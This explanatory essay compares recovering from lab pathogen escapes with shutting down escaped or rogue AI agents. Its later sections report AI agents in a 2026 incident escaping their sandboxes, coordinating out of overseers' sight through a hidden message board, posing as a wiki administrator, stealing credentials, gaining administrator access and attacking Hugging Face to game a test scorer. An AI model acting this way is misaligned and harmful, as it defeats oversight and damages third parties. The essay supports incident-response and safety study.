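# Recovering from an escape: medical countermeasures against epidemics and the shutdown of copied AI systems

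## What it means to recover from an escape

A laboratory escape begins when a pathogen becomes active outside the rooms meant to hold it, often in the body of a worker, and an AI escape begins when an AI system becomes active outside the computers and permissions its developer set for it. If a technician has carried a virus home on the bus, doctors can still isolate the technician, look for the other passengers and perhaps vaccinate the neighbourhood. If a model has got off its developer's servers, the developer can still cut its access, patch the machines it got into and hunt for copies. All of these remedies have limits, and the limits in the two cases differ more than the shared word "escape" suggests.

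When the United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, one objection was that, in President Nixon's words, biological warfare has "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Researchers and officials now also worry about losing control of AI systems that might copy themselves.

Stopping the spread of an escape does not repair the harm already done. A perfect quarantine on day 40 of an outbreak cannot help the people who died on day 30. Switching off an AI system does not retrieve the patient records it has already sent elsewhere. If it locked a hospital's computers, backups may restore them but cannot undo a patient's death during the outage. The spread of an escape can therefore be fully reversible even when the damage is permanent, and nearly every remedy acts on the spread.

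### Containment, elimination and eradication

Epidemiologists grade success against a disease by how far cases have fallen and by whether the effort can stop. The usual definitions go back to a 1997 workshop in Berlin. A disease is under control when deliberate effort has brought it down to a level the community accepts, and the effort has to continue. Elimination means no new cases in a defined area, such as a country. The effort still has to continue, because travellers can bring the disease back. Canada eliminated measles in 1998 and lost its elimination status in November 2025, after one chain of infection had lasted more than a year. Eradication means no new cases anywhere, permanently, so countermeasures can end. Smallpox is the only human disease to have been eradicated, and two laboratories still keep frozen stocks of the virus.

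Containment is a looser word. It means stopping further spread and harm, though some cases may remain.

People who respond to computer break-ins use some of these words in a narrower sense. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published the classic guide in 2012 and replaced it in 2025. The 2012 guide starts with preparation, moves to detection and analysis, then to containment, eradication and recovery, and ends with a review. Containment here might mean unplugging the infected machines. Eradication means deleting the malicious software, disabling the accounts the attacker used and fixing the flaw that let the attacker in. Recovery means returning the machines to normal work, often from clean backups. All of this happens inside one organisation's network, so a company that has "eradicated" a worm has done what an epidemiologist would call elimination, and the worm may still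 be spreading in other companies.

For copies of an AI system, the epidemiologists' sense of eradication is the useful one, because copies can sit in many networks and countries at once. In this sense, eradication means removing every active copy, so that countermeasures can end. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) adapts the computer-security steps to a dangerous AI and separates containment from what he calls threat neutralization. He separates them because a system may survive containment, and if the authorities relax their measures while it does, they have to start over.

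### What gets out

A trained AI model is a file containing billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. The processors, memory and power needed to run it are its compute. Weights are much easier to move than compute. A model with 500 billion weights at one byte each is a 500-gigabyte file, which fits on a single consumer drive. Running it at a useful speed requires holding all the weights in fast memory at once, which takes about eight data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A copy can also sit dormant on a drive for years at almost no cost, doing nothing until a person or another program starts it.

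A language model on its own only turns text into more text. Scientific American describes agents as models with tools attached that work through many steps by themselves. The software around the model gives it a task, and the model produces a command. The software runs that command on whatever computer it can reach and feeds the result back, and the model produces the next command. This cycle may repeat thousands of times. The commands can take effect on a server in another country while the weights stay in the developer's data centre. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a closed environment with few or no routes to the outside.

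"The AI escaped" can describe two very different events. In one, a breakout, AI agents act on outside systems while their model still runs on the developer's computers. Each further step requires another run of the model, which the developer can refuse. But the developer must first notice the breakout and know which of its many agents to stop, and any ordinary program an agent left on someone else's server will keep running without the model. Even so, the developer can stop the agents from its own computers, whereas closing a laboratory does not stop an infection that has already spread outside it.

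In a weight escape, a working copy of the weights reaches computers the developer does not control. The developer's off switch then works only on the developer's own copy.

Agents may also stay on the developer's own machines and run autonomously there without human knowledge or permission. Safety researchers call this a rogue deployment. The developer can reach the hardware, but nobody knows there is anything to switch off.

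*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses a similar classification, with four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is unauthorised access to someone else's system, which human criminals do every day. In October 2026, Sourbut wrote that AI systems had already broken in and broken out. He called full escape, which corresponds to a weight escape, and insider infiltration hypothetical "but perhaps nearby". His running example is the 2026 attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack was a breakout, although *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) had called it an "escape".

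His count still stood in early December 2026, when no developer, government or outside evaluator had publicly reported an AI system that moved its own weights onto outside computers. A successful escape might have gone unnoticed, however. In a 2024 laboratory test by Meinke and colleagues at Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, a model copied what its instructions presented as its own weights to a new server. In March 2023 someone leaked real weights by posting the files of LLaMA, a model that Meta had shared only with approved researchers, for anyone to download. That was a weight escape by the plain definition, even though a human carried it out.

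### The reproduction number

Whether an outbreak grows or shrinks depends on how many new cases each case produces. Epidemiologists call the average the reproduction number, R, and write R0 for its value before immunity or countermeasures. In the simplest model it is a product:

R = (new infections per case per day) × (days a case stays infectious)

Suppose each infected person infects someone every two days and stays infectious for six. Each case then leads to 0.5 × 6 = 3 more, so R is 3, and one case grows to 3, 9, 27, 81 and then 243 new cases. If health workers find and isolate each person a day and a half after that person becomes infectious, R drops to 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. A hundred cases then lead to 75, about 56 and then 42 new cases, and the outbreak dies out after roughly 400 cases in total (100 / (1 − 0.75)). This takes no cure, and health workers don't have to prevent every infection.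 Any R below 1 eventually ends the outbreak, but if R is just below 1, ending it is slow and expensive.

The same arithmetic applies to copies of a model. The first factor becomes the rate at which a running copy sets up new ones, which depends heavily on how much suitable hardware it can get. The second becomes the time until someone shuts that copy down. The analogy is weaker for the second factor, because an infected person usually recovers or dies within a limited period, with or without treatment, while a copy can run for as long as it has compute. Nobody has measured either factor in the wild because there has been no escaped population to observe, so any R for escaped AI is an assumption.

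### Loss of control

The 2026 International AI Safety Report, Gruetzemacher's starting point, defines "loss of control" narrowly, as scenarios in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or ...". Experts disagree about whether such scenarios will ever happen.

The breakouts of 2026 do not meet that standard, since the developers were still running the models and could stop them. Others use a lower standard. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, places three incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of the institute's loss-of-control scale. In one, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude used social engineering, the manipulation of people to get access or information, during cyber testing that Britain's AI Security Institute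 had permitted. Because standards differ, people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether "loss of control" has already occurred.

Gruetzemacher emphasizes the definition's distinction between a loss of control that would be extremely costly to reverse and one that would be impossible to reverse. Governments need a response plan for the first, but only work done beforehand can help with the second. He adds that "impossible" may mean a permanently worse state of affairs rather than extinction.

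The split is not clear-cut, because it depends on people as well as on the AI. Gruetzemacher argues that preparation can move a scenario from impossible to extremely costly, for instance by installing physical switches for energy infrastructure that no software can override. Neglect can have the opposite effect. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines a case that ought to be manageable, a moderately dangerous system on hardware that the authorities can identify, and concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut its electricity fast enough. Much of the difficulty comes from unsettled law and the data centre's on-site backup power, and none of it from the AI itself. During an incident, officials would probably not know whether recovery was impossible or only extremely costly.

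### Five measures of reversibility

Two categories are too few to compare a measles outbreak with an AI system's escape, or a vaccine with a software patch. Five measures allow a finer comparison: how long detection takes, how fast the cases or copies spread, what share of them a remedy can remove, how likely they are to return, and how much the remedy costs.

How quickly an escape must be detected depends on how fast it spreads. R alone doesn't measure that speed, because it counts new cases per generation and leaves out how long a generation lasts. If each generation lasts four days in the outbreak with an R of 3, the newest generation has 243 cases after 20 days undetected and 59,049 after 40. If a generation took one hour, as it might for software with hardware already available, the same growth would take ten hours. A detection time of one day, which is excellent in public health, would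 then be far too slow. In a breakout, no new copies of the weights are spreading, so speed depends more on how many outside systems the agents reach per hour.

Whether a remedy ends an escape depends on R as well as on the share of copies it removes. Suppose a clean-up removes 99 per cent of 1,000 copies, leaving ten. If R is still 3, the clean-up only delays the spread, and the fifth generation after it has 2,430 copies. If other measures have meanwhile pushed R down to 0.75, the ten produce about 30 more in total and the line dies out.

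The chance of return depends on what is left once the active cases are gone. A disease can come back from animals that carry it, from a traveller or from a laboratory freezer. An AI system can come back from a dormant copy, and Gruetzemacher expects an adversarial system to deliberately leave such copies on scattered devices. Even if a breakout leaves no outside copy, it can happen again if the developer restarts the same model behind the same faulty barrier. If the chance of return stays high, countermeasures have to continue, and the most anyone can claim is containment.

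The measures of a recovery include the damage that the remedy does. Isolation takes away people's liberty and wages. Disconnecting a network stops the legitimate work on it, and a wide power cut endangers patients on life support. Gruetzemacher counts that harm alongside whatever the AI has done. This damage also affects the other measures, because officials put off a damaging remedy until they are sure they need it, and the cases or copies multiply while they wait.

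## Quarantine and contact tracing

Health workers can stop an outbreak without a drug or a vaccine if they can find the infected people and keep them apart from everyone else until they can no longer spread the infection. Shutting down a running AI agent works in much the same way.

Isolation means separating people who are ill. Quarantine means separating people who may have caught the disease but feel well, until enough time has passed to tell whether they are infected. People used both long before they knew about viruses. The Institute of Medicine's *Isolation and Quarantine* (2004) mentions the separation of people with leprosy in the Bible, the plague measures of 14th-century Europe, and ships that had to wait in harbour for 40 days.

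### How isolation lowers R

Contact tracing starts with a case definition, a short list of symptoms and circumstances that doctors use to decide whom to report. Hospital staff put each patient who fits it in a separate room and wear protective equipment when they go in. Investigators then ask the patient, or the family, whom the patient has been near. Those contacts stay at home for as long as symptoms can take to appear, and someone checks on them every day. Most stay well and go back to work. The few who fall ill are already away from other people, and investigators then trace their contacts too.

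Isolation lowers R by reducing the days an infectious person spends among others, and tracing extends this to people who have not yet seen a doctor. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing in Emerging Epidemics* (2006) places tracing between measures aimed only at known cases, which use few resources but often fail, and measures aimed at the whole population, which usually work but use many.

Whether isolation is enough depends on when people are infectious. Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, modelled an infected person with two curves, one for how infectious the person is on each day and one for the chance that symptoms have not yet appeared. The total area under the first curve is R0. The share of that area that comes before symptoms is θ (theta), which also includes transmission by people who never develop symptoms. If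 isolation prevents a fraction ε (epsilon) of the transmission that comes after symptoms, then

R = R0[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − ε)]

The first term in the brackets is transmission before anyone knows the person is ill, which isolation does not reduce. The second is later transmission that occurs because isolation is imperfect.

Whether isolating people with symptoms can stop an outbreak depends partly on how much transmission happens before symptoms appear. If R0 is 3 and isolation prevents 90 per cent of transmission after symptoms appear, a disease with a tenth of its transmission before symptoms has an R of 3 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.57, and the outbreak dies out. If half of transmission happens before symptoms, R is 3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1.65, and the outbreak grows.

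Better isolation in hospitals would not control the second outbreak. With perfect isolation, ε is 1 and the formula reduces to R0 × θ, the average number of people each infected person infects before showing symptoms. This number is below 1 only if θ is below 1/R0, which is one third for an R0 of 3.

Delay in isolating patients has the same effect as early infectiousness. A patient who stays at work with a fever for two days infects people during those days, and Fraser and colleagues count all transmission before isolation as part of θ. If slow diagnosis raises θ from 0.1 to 0.3 in the example, R rises from 0.57 to 1.11, and an outbreak that was dying out starts to grow.

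Contact tracing can prevent the transmission before symptoms that isolation misses, because contacts in quarantine cannot infect others even before they feel ill. In the outbreak with an R of 1.65, tracers would have to reach about 40 per cent of newly infected people before they infected anyone to bring R below 1 (1.65 × 0.6 = 0.99). This rough calculation overstates the effect of tracing, because investigators learn of contacts only through cases they have found. When a patient escapes isolation, that patient's contacts usually go untraced too. Fraser and colleagues found that their own equations overestimated the effect of tracing for this reason, sometimes substantially, and used simulations of individual people instead.

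They then estimated R0 and θ for four viruses from published studies. The last column below, derived from the 1/R0 rule, gives the highest R0 that perfect, immediate isolation could control without tracing.

| Disease | Estimated R0 | Share of transmission before symptoms (θ) | Highest controllable R0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 (Hong Kong) | under 11% | at least 9 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | up to 20% | at least 5 |
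| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30% to 50% | 2 to 3.3 |
| HIV | above 1, up to about 5 | over 80% | under 1.25 |

SARS can be controlled by a wide margin. Even at the top of both ranges, isolation that is 90 per cent effective leaves R at about 0.8. Smallpox at its most contagious needs tracing too, and the combination controls it in the simulations, though in these the tracers miss nobody. Other modellers had been more pessimistic about smallpox, largely because, according to Fraser and colleagues, they assumed far too much transmission before the rash. Influenza looks very hard to control even with 90 per cent quarantine and tracing. It also spreads too fast for these measures, with about two days between infection and symptoms. HIV spreads slowly, but patients can transmit it for years before they feel ill.

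### SARS in 2003

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus disease for which there was no vaccine, broke out in southern China, where the first patient fell ill on 16 November 2002. The last fell ill in Taiwan on 15 June 2003, apart from a few later reports from the United States, which used a different case definition. *Summary of probable SARS cases with onset of illness* (2015), from the World Health Organization (WHO), lists 8,096 probable cases and 774 deaths in 29 countries and territories. *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain* (2004), in the Bulletin of the World Health Organization, reports that WHO declared the virus under control on 5 July 2003.

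The quarantines covered far more people than there were patients. According to CDC, the US public-health agency, Beijing had 2,521 probable cases and 193 deaths, and officials there quarantined about 30,000 people. Taiwan had 346 probable cases and 37 deaths. CDC counted 131,132 people in quarantine there, of whom 50,319 were close contacts of patients and the other 80,813 were travellers from affected areas.

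Hsieh, King and colleagues (2005) report in *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan* that more than 150,000 people were quarantined, of whom 24 had a laboratory-confirmed infection. They concluded that quarantine had helped indirectly, by getting those 24 people diagnosed sooner. The formula predicts this. When almost nobody spreads a disease before falling ill, keeping healthy contacts at home prevents little by itself, and the benefit comes from isolating contacts on their first day of fever instead of the fifth. Based on a survey in one Beijing district, Chinese investigators recommended quarantining only people who had been in contact with patients.

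Isolation also has to work inside the hospital. Of the 8,096 patients, 1,706 were health workers, about one in five, and in Canada and Singapore the share was above 40 per cent. Isolating patients in a ward without proper masks and routines shifts transmission from their families to the nurses. Protective equipment, faster diagnosis, isolation and quarantine all worked by keeping the virus away from new people, but cities introduced them more or less together, so it is impossible to tell from the 2003 figures how much each contributed.

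### The SARS laboratory escapes

The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in three cities within a year. Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026) examine these escapes in some detail in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, which lists 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 led to cases in the community and 29 to deaths.

In August 2003 a graduate student in Singapore caught SARS while working with West Nile virus samples that were contaminated with SARS virus. Investigators identified 84 contacts at home, at work, in hospital and elsewhere, and 25 of them were quarantined at home. That December a military scientist in Taipei caught SARS after finding a leaking waste bag and cleaning it up badly because he was in a hurry to travel. He then flew to a conference in Singapore. According to early reports, 95 of his contacts were quarantined,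 but WHO's investigators counted 74. Neither infection spread further, and both patients recovered, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* of April 2004.

The 2004 SARS escape in Beijing was worse. Staff at the National Institute of Virology treated live virus with chemicals meant to kill it, never properly tested whether the treatment worked, and then used the material in a laboratory without the precautions for live virus (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2006, in *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*). This was the most likely source of the outbreak. A trainee at the institute developed a high fever on 25 March and took the train home to Anhui province while ill. Her mother nursed her, caught the disease and died. A hospital nurse in Beijing also caught it, and doctors treated her for an ordinary lung infection and then for suspected tuberculosis. Three of the nurse's relatives and two patients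 in her ward fell ill between 16 and 19 April.

Nobody suspected SARS until 19 April, and a blood test confirmed it two days later. Officials closed the institute on 23 April and quarantined 747 people in Beijing and 115 in Anhui for 14 days. No further cases appeared among them or anywhere else. The outbreak had nine cases, including a second researcher who had caught the virus separately at the institute, and one death. WHO declared it over in mid-May.

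The response began four weeks after the first fever but still contained the outbreak. This was possible because SARS patients carry the most virus between five and ten days after symptoms begin, so a doctor who isolates someone on day three does so before this peak. Doctors in Beijing identified the last five patients as suspected cases six to nine days after they fell ill, and none of the five infected anyone. Several of Liang's co-authors worked for the Beijing health authorities whose response they praise, but WHO also judged the response swift and effective once the outbreak had been detected.

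The system had failed badly before the alarm. Two other people at the same institute had caught SARS in February and gone to hospital, but their infections were confirmed only by blood tests in May. Dhawan and colleagues suspect that the institute knew about the infections earlier and did not disclose them.

Those two February infections also make it harder to credit quarantine with stopping the virus in Singapore and Taipei. Neither researcher infected anybody, although no one was tracing their contacts for SARS. A small number of patients caused a large share of SARS infections, so many patients infected nobody, and a single escaped case had a fair chance of infecting nobody regardless of what officials did. The spring outbreak in Beijing is better evidence for quarantine, because the virus had already passed through three generations of patients when isolation began.

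Transmission stopped completely after each of these escapes, but the virus still existed. In Beijing alone, 13 institutions had held specimens, and WHO recorded four people in Guangdong who fell ill in the winter of 2003–04, presumably after catching the virus from a source in the environment. Either the specimens or the environmental source could have started a new outbreak.

### The influenza virus that came back in 1977

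H1N1 influenza disappeared from human populations in 1957. In May 1977 Chinese laboratories isolated it again in Tientsin, Liaoning and Jilin at almost the same time, and within about a year it had spread worldwide. Its surface protein was more than 98 per cent identical to those of strains from around 1950. Influenza changes constantly as it spreads and should have looked quite different after 27 years of infecting people or animals, so this virus had very probably been kept in a freezer.

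How it got out is still in dispute. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, compare three accounts:

- **A laboratory accident.** This accounts for the old genes. But WHO ruled it out at the time, after Soviet and Chinese laboratories said that they had never kept the virus or had not worked with it for a long time, and a single accident fits poorly with an almost simultaneous appearance in three places.
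- **A vaccine trial.** Both countries had tested live, weakened influenza vaccines on people. Many of the 1977 samples grew badly at higher temperatures, a typical result of weakening a virus for a vaccine. An outbreak of swine influenza at Fort Dix, a US army base, had also revived interest in H1N1 vaccines the year before.
- **Deliberate release.** The Soviet Union had a large biological weapons programme, and the virus mainly struck people of military age. Experts do not think that the programme seriously pursued influenza, however.

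The vaccine-trial account fits the most facts, but nobody has proved it. Rozo and Gronvall favour it without calling the matter settled, and later researchers have leaned the same way. Burke and Schleunes (2024), in *A Self-Fulfilling Prophecy Pandemic*, start their chronology with Fort Dix and the American vaccination programme that followed. Kalyar (2024), in *Origin of the H1N1 (Russian influenza) pandemic of 1977*, scored the evidence with a standard risk-assessment tool and found a high probability of an unnatural origin, consistent with a live vaccine that had not been weakened enough. The most direct testimony is second-hand and comes from the Chinese virologist Chi-Ming Chu, who told his American colleague Peter Palese about trials that had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1.

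The dispute matters less for recovery than it might seem, because in all three accounts people put a stored virus back into circulation and nobody managed to remove it. *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* (2006) still counted H1 among the subtypes infecting people. The returned strain circulated for about 32 years and had long been part of ordinary seasonal influenza when another H1N1 virus, the 2009 pandemic strain, displaced it.

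Quarantine had little chance of stopping the 1977 influenza epidemic. At the US Air Force Academy in Colorado, 3,280 cadets, 76 per cent of the total, fell ill in nine days. Dhawan and colleagues write that WHO first heard of the virus in September 1977, while *The Growing Phenomenon of 'Frozen' Virus Genome Sequences* (2024) gives the date as December. Even September was four months after the first samples, enough time for about 40 generations of infection at three days each. The virus was also mild, killing about 5 per 100,000 people, slightly fewer than an ordinary influenza season, so governments had little reason to impose quarantine. The epidemic shows how permanent an escape can be, but it is therefore a poor test of strict isolation.

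### COVID-19

COVID-19 is a much better test of quarantine and contact tracing, because governments tried very hard to contain it. The virus may not have escaped from a laboratory. A WHO advisory group considers natural spread from animals the best-supported explanation of its origin, but lacks the information to rule out a laboratory incident.

The same measures did not end COVID-19, although the virus that causes it is a close relative of the one that caused SARS. A key reason, according to Thompson, Bansal and colleagues (2026) in *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, is that people without symptoms cause a substantial proportion of infections. SARS killed about 800 people before it stopped, whereas COVID-19 has killed millions and the virus still circulates.

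Isolation slowed the spread of COVID-19. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19* (2023) reviews the research on tracing, including an early modelling study in which isolation and tracing alone could not control most plausible outbreaks within three months but did make them smaller. In another model, tracing 71 per cent of contacts would bring R from 3 to below 1. That model assumes tracers reach all of those contacts before they infect anyone, which is a strong assumption for a fast-spreading virus. Several countries tried to speed up tracing with mobile phone apps, with varying success.

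*Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* (2020) reports that authorities isolated sick people more and more effectively early in the pandemic, which probably raised the share of infections that came from people with few symptoms. In the example with θ at 0.5, isolation that is 90 per cent effective cuts infections from visibly ill people from 0.5 to 0.05, so people who do not look ill cause 0.5 of the remaining 0.55, or 91 per cent. More hospital isolation can do almost nothing about those infections, but mass testing can reduce them because it finds infected people who have no symptoms, which in effect lowers θ.

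Countries including Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and China tried to eliminate COVID-19 within their borders. Many others restricted whole populations to keep hospitals from filling up, and the restrictions caused serious social harm. Vaccines later made severe illness less likely, but none of these measures eradicated the virus.

### Sverdlovsk, where nothing spread

Some escapes kill people without starting an epidemic. On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores drifted out of a military microbiology facility in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reconstructed events from interviews, gravestones, autopsy notes and a list of families who received compensation. It documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors. Most victims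 had lived or worked in a strip about four kilometres long, downwind of the facility, and livestock died along the same line as far as 50 kilometres away.

New patients kept falling ill for nearly six weeks from spores the wind had carried in a single morning or afternoon, though from a hospital the cases might have looked like a spreading epidemic. Meselson and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had caught anthrax from another person, so R among people was zero, and isolating the patients could not have saved anyone. Help was needed for people who had already breathed in spores, and finding them required knowing where the cloud had gone, which the official story hid. Instead, police shot stray dogs and inspectors burned meat at checkpoints.

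### What decides whether isolation works

Isolation matters only if a pathogen spreads between people, and its effectiveness then depends on both R0 and θ. A high θ is no obstacle if the disease barely spreads. *Quantifying H5N1 outbreak potential and control effectiveness in high-risk agricultural populations* (2025) simulated outbreaks of bird influenza in people, with an R0 of 1.1, 40 per cent of infections causing no symptoms, and tracers reaching only 40 per cent of contacts. That modest effort still cut the average outbreak from 41 cases to fewer than 10. It would have achieved far less at an R0 of 3. R0 can also rise during an outbreak, as it did in Britain when the more contagious Alpha variant of COVID-19 took hold and the government had to tighten its restrictions.

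The time between one infection and the next determines whether the theoretical margin is usable in practice. Fraser and colleagues assumed isolation without delay, so their threshold is the same whether a disease doubles in two days or in a month. Investigators who have to work through a list of contacts by telephone will find the faster disease much harder to contain. Symptoms also matter because they affect how soon people are isolated. The main smallpox rash follows a fever that sends most people to bed, whereas someone with the first signs of influenza may well finish the working day. In Beijing, doctors mistook SARS for pneumonia and tuberculosis for two weeks in a patient who was already in hospital.

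If a few people cause most infections, isolating them early prevents far more spread than isolating the same number of typical patients, but nobody can reliably identify them beforehand. Tracers can work backwards from a known patient to find the person or event that was the source of the infection, since that source has often infected others too.

Officials also have to find the last chain of transmission before they stop looking. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus from the Pirbright laboratory site in England infected cattle on nearby farms. Vets slaughtered the animals, the farming equivalent of isolation. Officials then relaxed surveillance and lifted the limits on moving livestock, but they had missed one infected farm. The disease was back by mid-September, and six of the eight infected premises belonged to this second cluster.

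## Monitoring and shutdown on the developer's own computers

After the Pirbright leak, officials had to find every infected farm, and they missed one. A developer can more easily find agents that have broken out, because they all run in its own data centres. An agent needs the model for each further step, so ending its run stops it. The developer does not have to work out which agents have misbehaved, because it can end every run of a test, or of a model, at once.

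The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026 demonstrated this by accident. OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, to examine what its agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that many of the attacking agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of every central coordinator the researchers had identified. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. The researchers do not know why so many runs ended then. The attack had also turned up little that the agents could use, so the ended runs probably explain only part of the fall.

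OpenAI could have ended the attack at any moment, but it did not begin stopping the runs until 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended. Some of its staff had seen signs of trouble in May.

### The warnings before July

When OpenAI trains or tests agents, it puts each one in its own sandbox. In early 2026 many of these sandboxes had no internet access, but agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download it from a shared internal store running a product called Artifactory. The store itself had limited internet access. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026, describes how agents used the store to leave messages for each other and to get out of their sandboxes.

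On 12 May an agent that needed an unavailable file for its task left a note in the store asking any other agent to upload the file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began adding their own. By 26 May, agents had exploited a flaw in the store to make it fetch things from the internet for them. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some cases of forbidden internet access, but this did not lead to a wider response.

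OpenAI's agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki, which they were using as a message board that month. Some of them posed as its administrator. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, writes that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September.

The best chance to stop the escape came on 27 June. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, and had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. On 26 June, agents in the test had gained administrator control of the store. The next day, a security monitor flagged a scan of the internal network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need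 to stop the run, although stopping it would have meant losing only one test.

Late on 4 July the store crashed under the agents' traffic. Responders investigating the crash found that agents had created their own user account and installed their own programs. The responders took the store offline on 5 July, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw that had given the agents administrator control. They had a rebuilt store running early the next morning. These steps wiped the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although other staff had already noticed the message board twice.

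The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July (all times are UTC), agents were back on the internet, and that afternoon they had a new message board, this time written in folder names.

The repair failed this quickly because the responders had fixed the store and then restarted the source of the trouble, like a hospital that disinfects a ward and then readmits the same untreated patients. One of the two models in the test, an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, had trained during the weeks when the first message board and the internet route were open. OpenAI had also trained it to persist, and many of its tasks were probably impossible. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

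### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them used the new message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The attack spread among the agents somewhat like an infection. More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of its first message. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack soon joined in. The attack could spread without new copies of the model because it drew on agents that were already running. OpenAI unknowingly gave it more agents to spread to by launching further batches on 10 and 11 July.

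The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Early news accounts described the attack as a search for the test's answers, but the agents had worked out within hours how to produce a correct answer to any task without solving it. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check for this, so the attack gained them nothing.

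On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online and posted them to the board. Early the next morning agents extracted some passwords and keys from one of Hugging Face's machines, and that afternoon they ran their first commands there. In under 13 hours they went from a single foothold to administrator access across several groups of servers. By the end of 13 July agents had run code on 41 of the worker processes that handle users' datasets and had downloaded four private code repositories.

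Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its monitoring system uses a language model to separate serious security signals from routine ones, and a combination of signals revealed the agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff closed the flaws the agents had used to get in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. They first tried to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The staff then used GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, on their own machines. The reconstruction took hours instead of the usual days.

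This was elimination rather than eradication, because the source of the attack was still active elsewhere. Hugging Face could not stop any of the runs, and when it published its account on 16 July, it did not know whose model was behind the attack. By then, OpenAI's agents were gaining access to OpenAI's own internal systems.

### The alarm on 19 July

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruders had accessed OpenAI's data. Two days later, at 12:03, OpenAI's security monitor flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the software store. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

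In those five and a half hours, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the security monitor. They also took control of the server that the store ran on and created a new administrator account.

Some of the agents active that day ran on a different internal model. They found a signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to make themselves administrators again. The METR investigator Ajeya Cotra said in an interview (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Ajeya Cotra*) that these later agents had also found the earlier message board and built on the work recorded there. A clean-up has to follow every shutdown, because ending a run stops the agent but leaves its files, accounts and stolen keys where the next agent can use them.

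On 20 July, OpenAI learned of its part in the attack. Its responders had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had already done so. The companies then compared their findings and saw that the same outside account appeared in both investigations. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that the FBI had heard of the intrusion before OpenAI noticed its agents' role, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

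Containment took another ten days:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping all active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled 311 parts of the store used for messages, blocked ExploitGym entirely and cut the sandboxes' outbound network access |
| 21 July | Disclosed its involvement publicly |
| By 23 July | Shut down all known work with the internal model's family and locked down the weights |
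| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the internal model and of models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found one more, little-used version from the same family and shut it down |

As the last entry shows, a developer keeps many saved versions of a model and can shut down only the ones it has a record of, even on its own computers. OpenAI moved the saved versions into restricted storage and removed the copies that researchers had been using.

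The shutdown was also disruptive. OpenAI wrote in its summary of the technical report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that it had paused part of the training of its newest models and that its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. But nobody outside OpenAI had to stay at home or lose electricity, so the disruption fell mostly on the company that had caused the problem.

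### Whether any weights left

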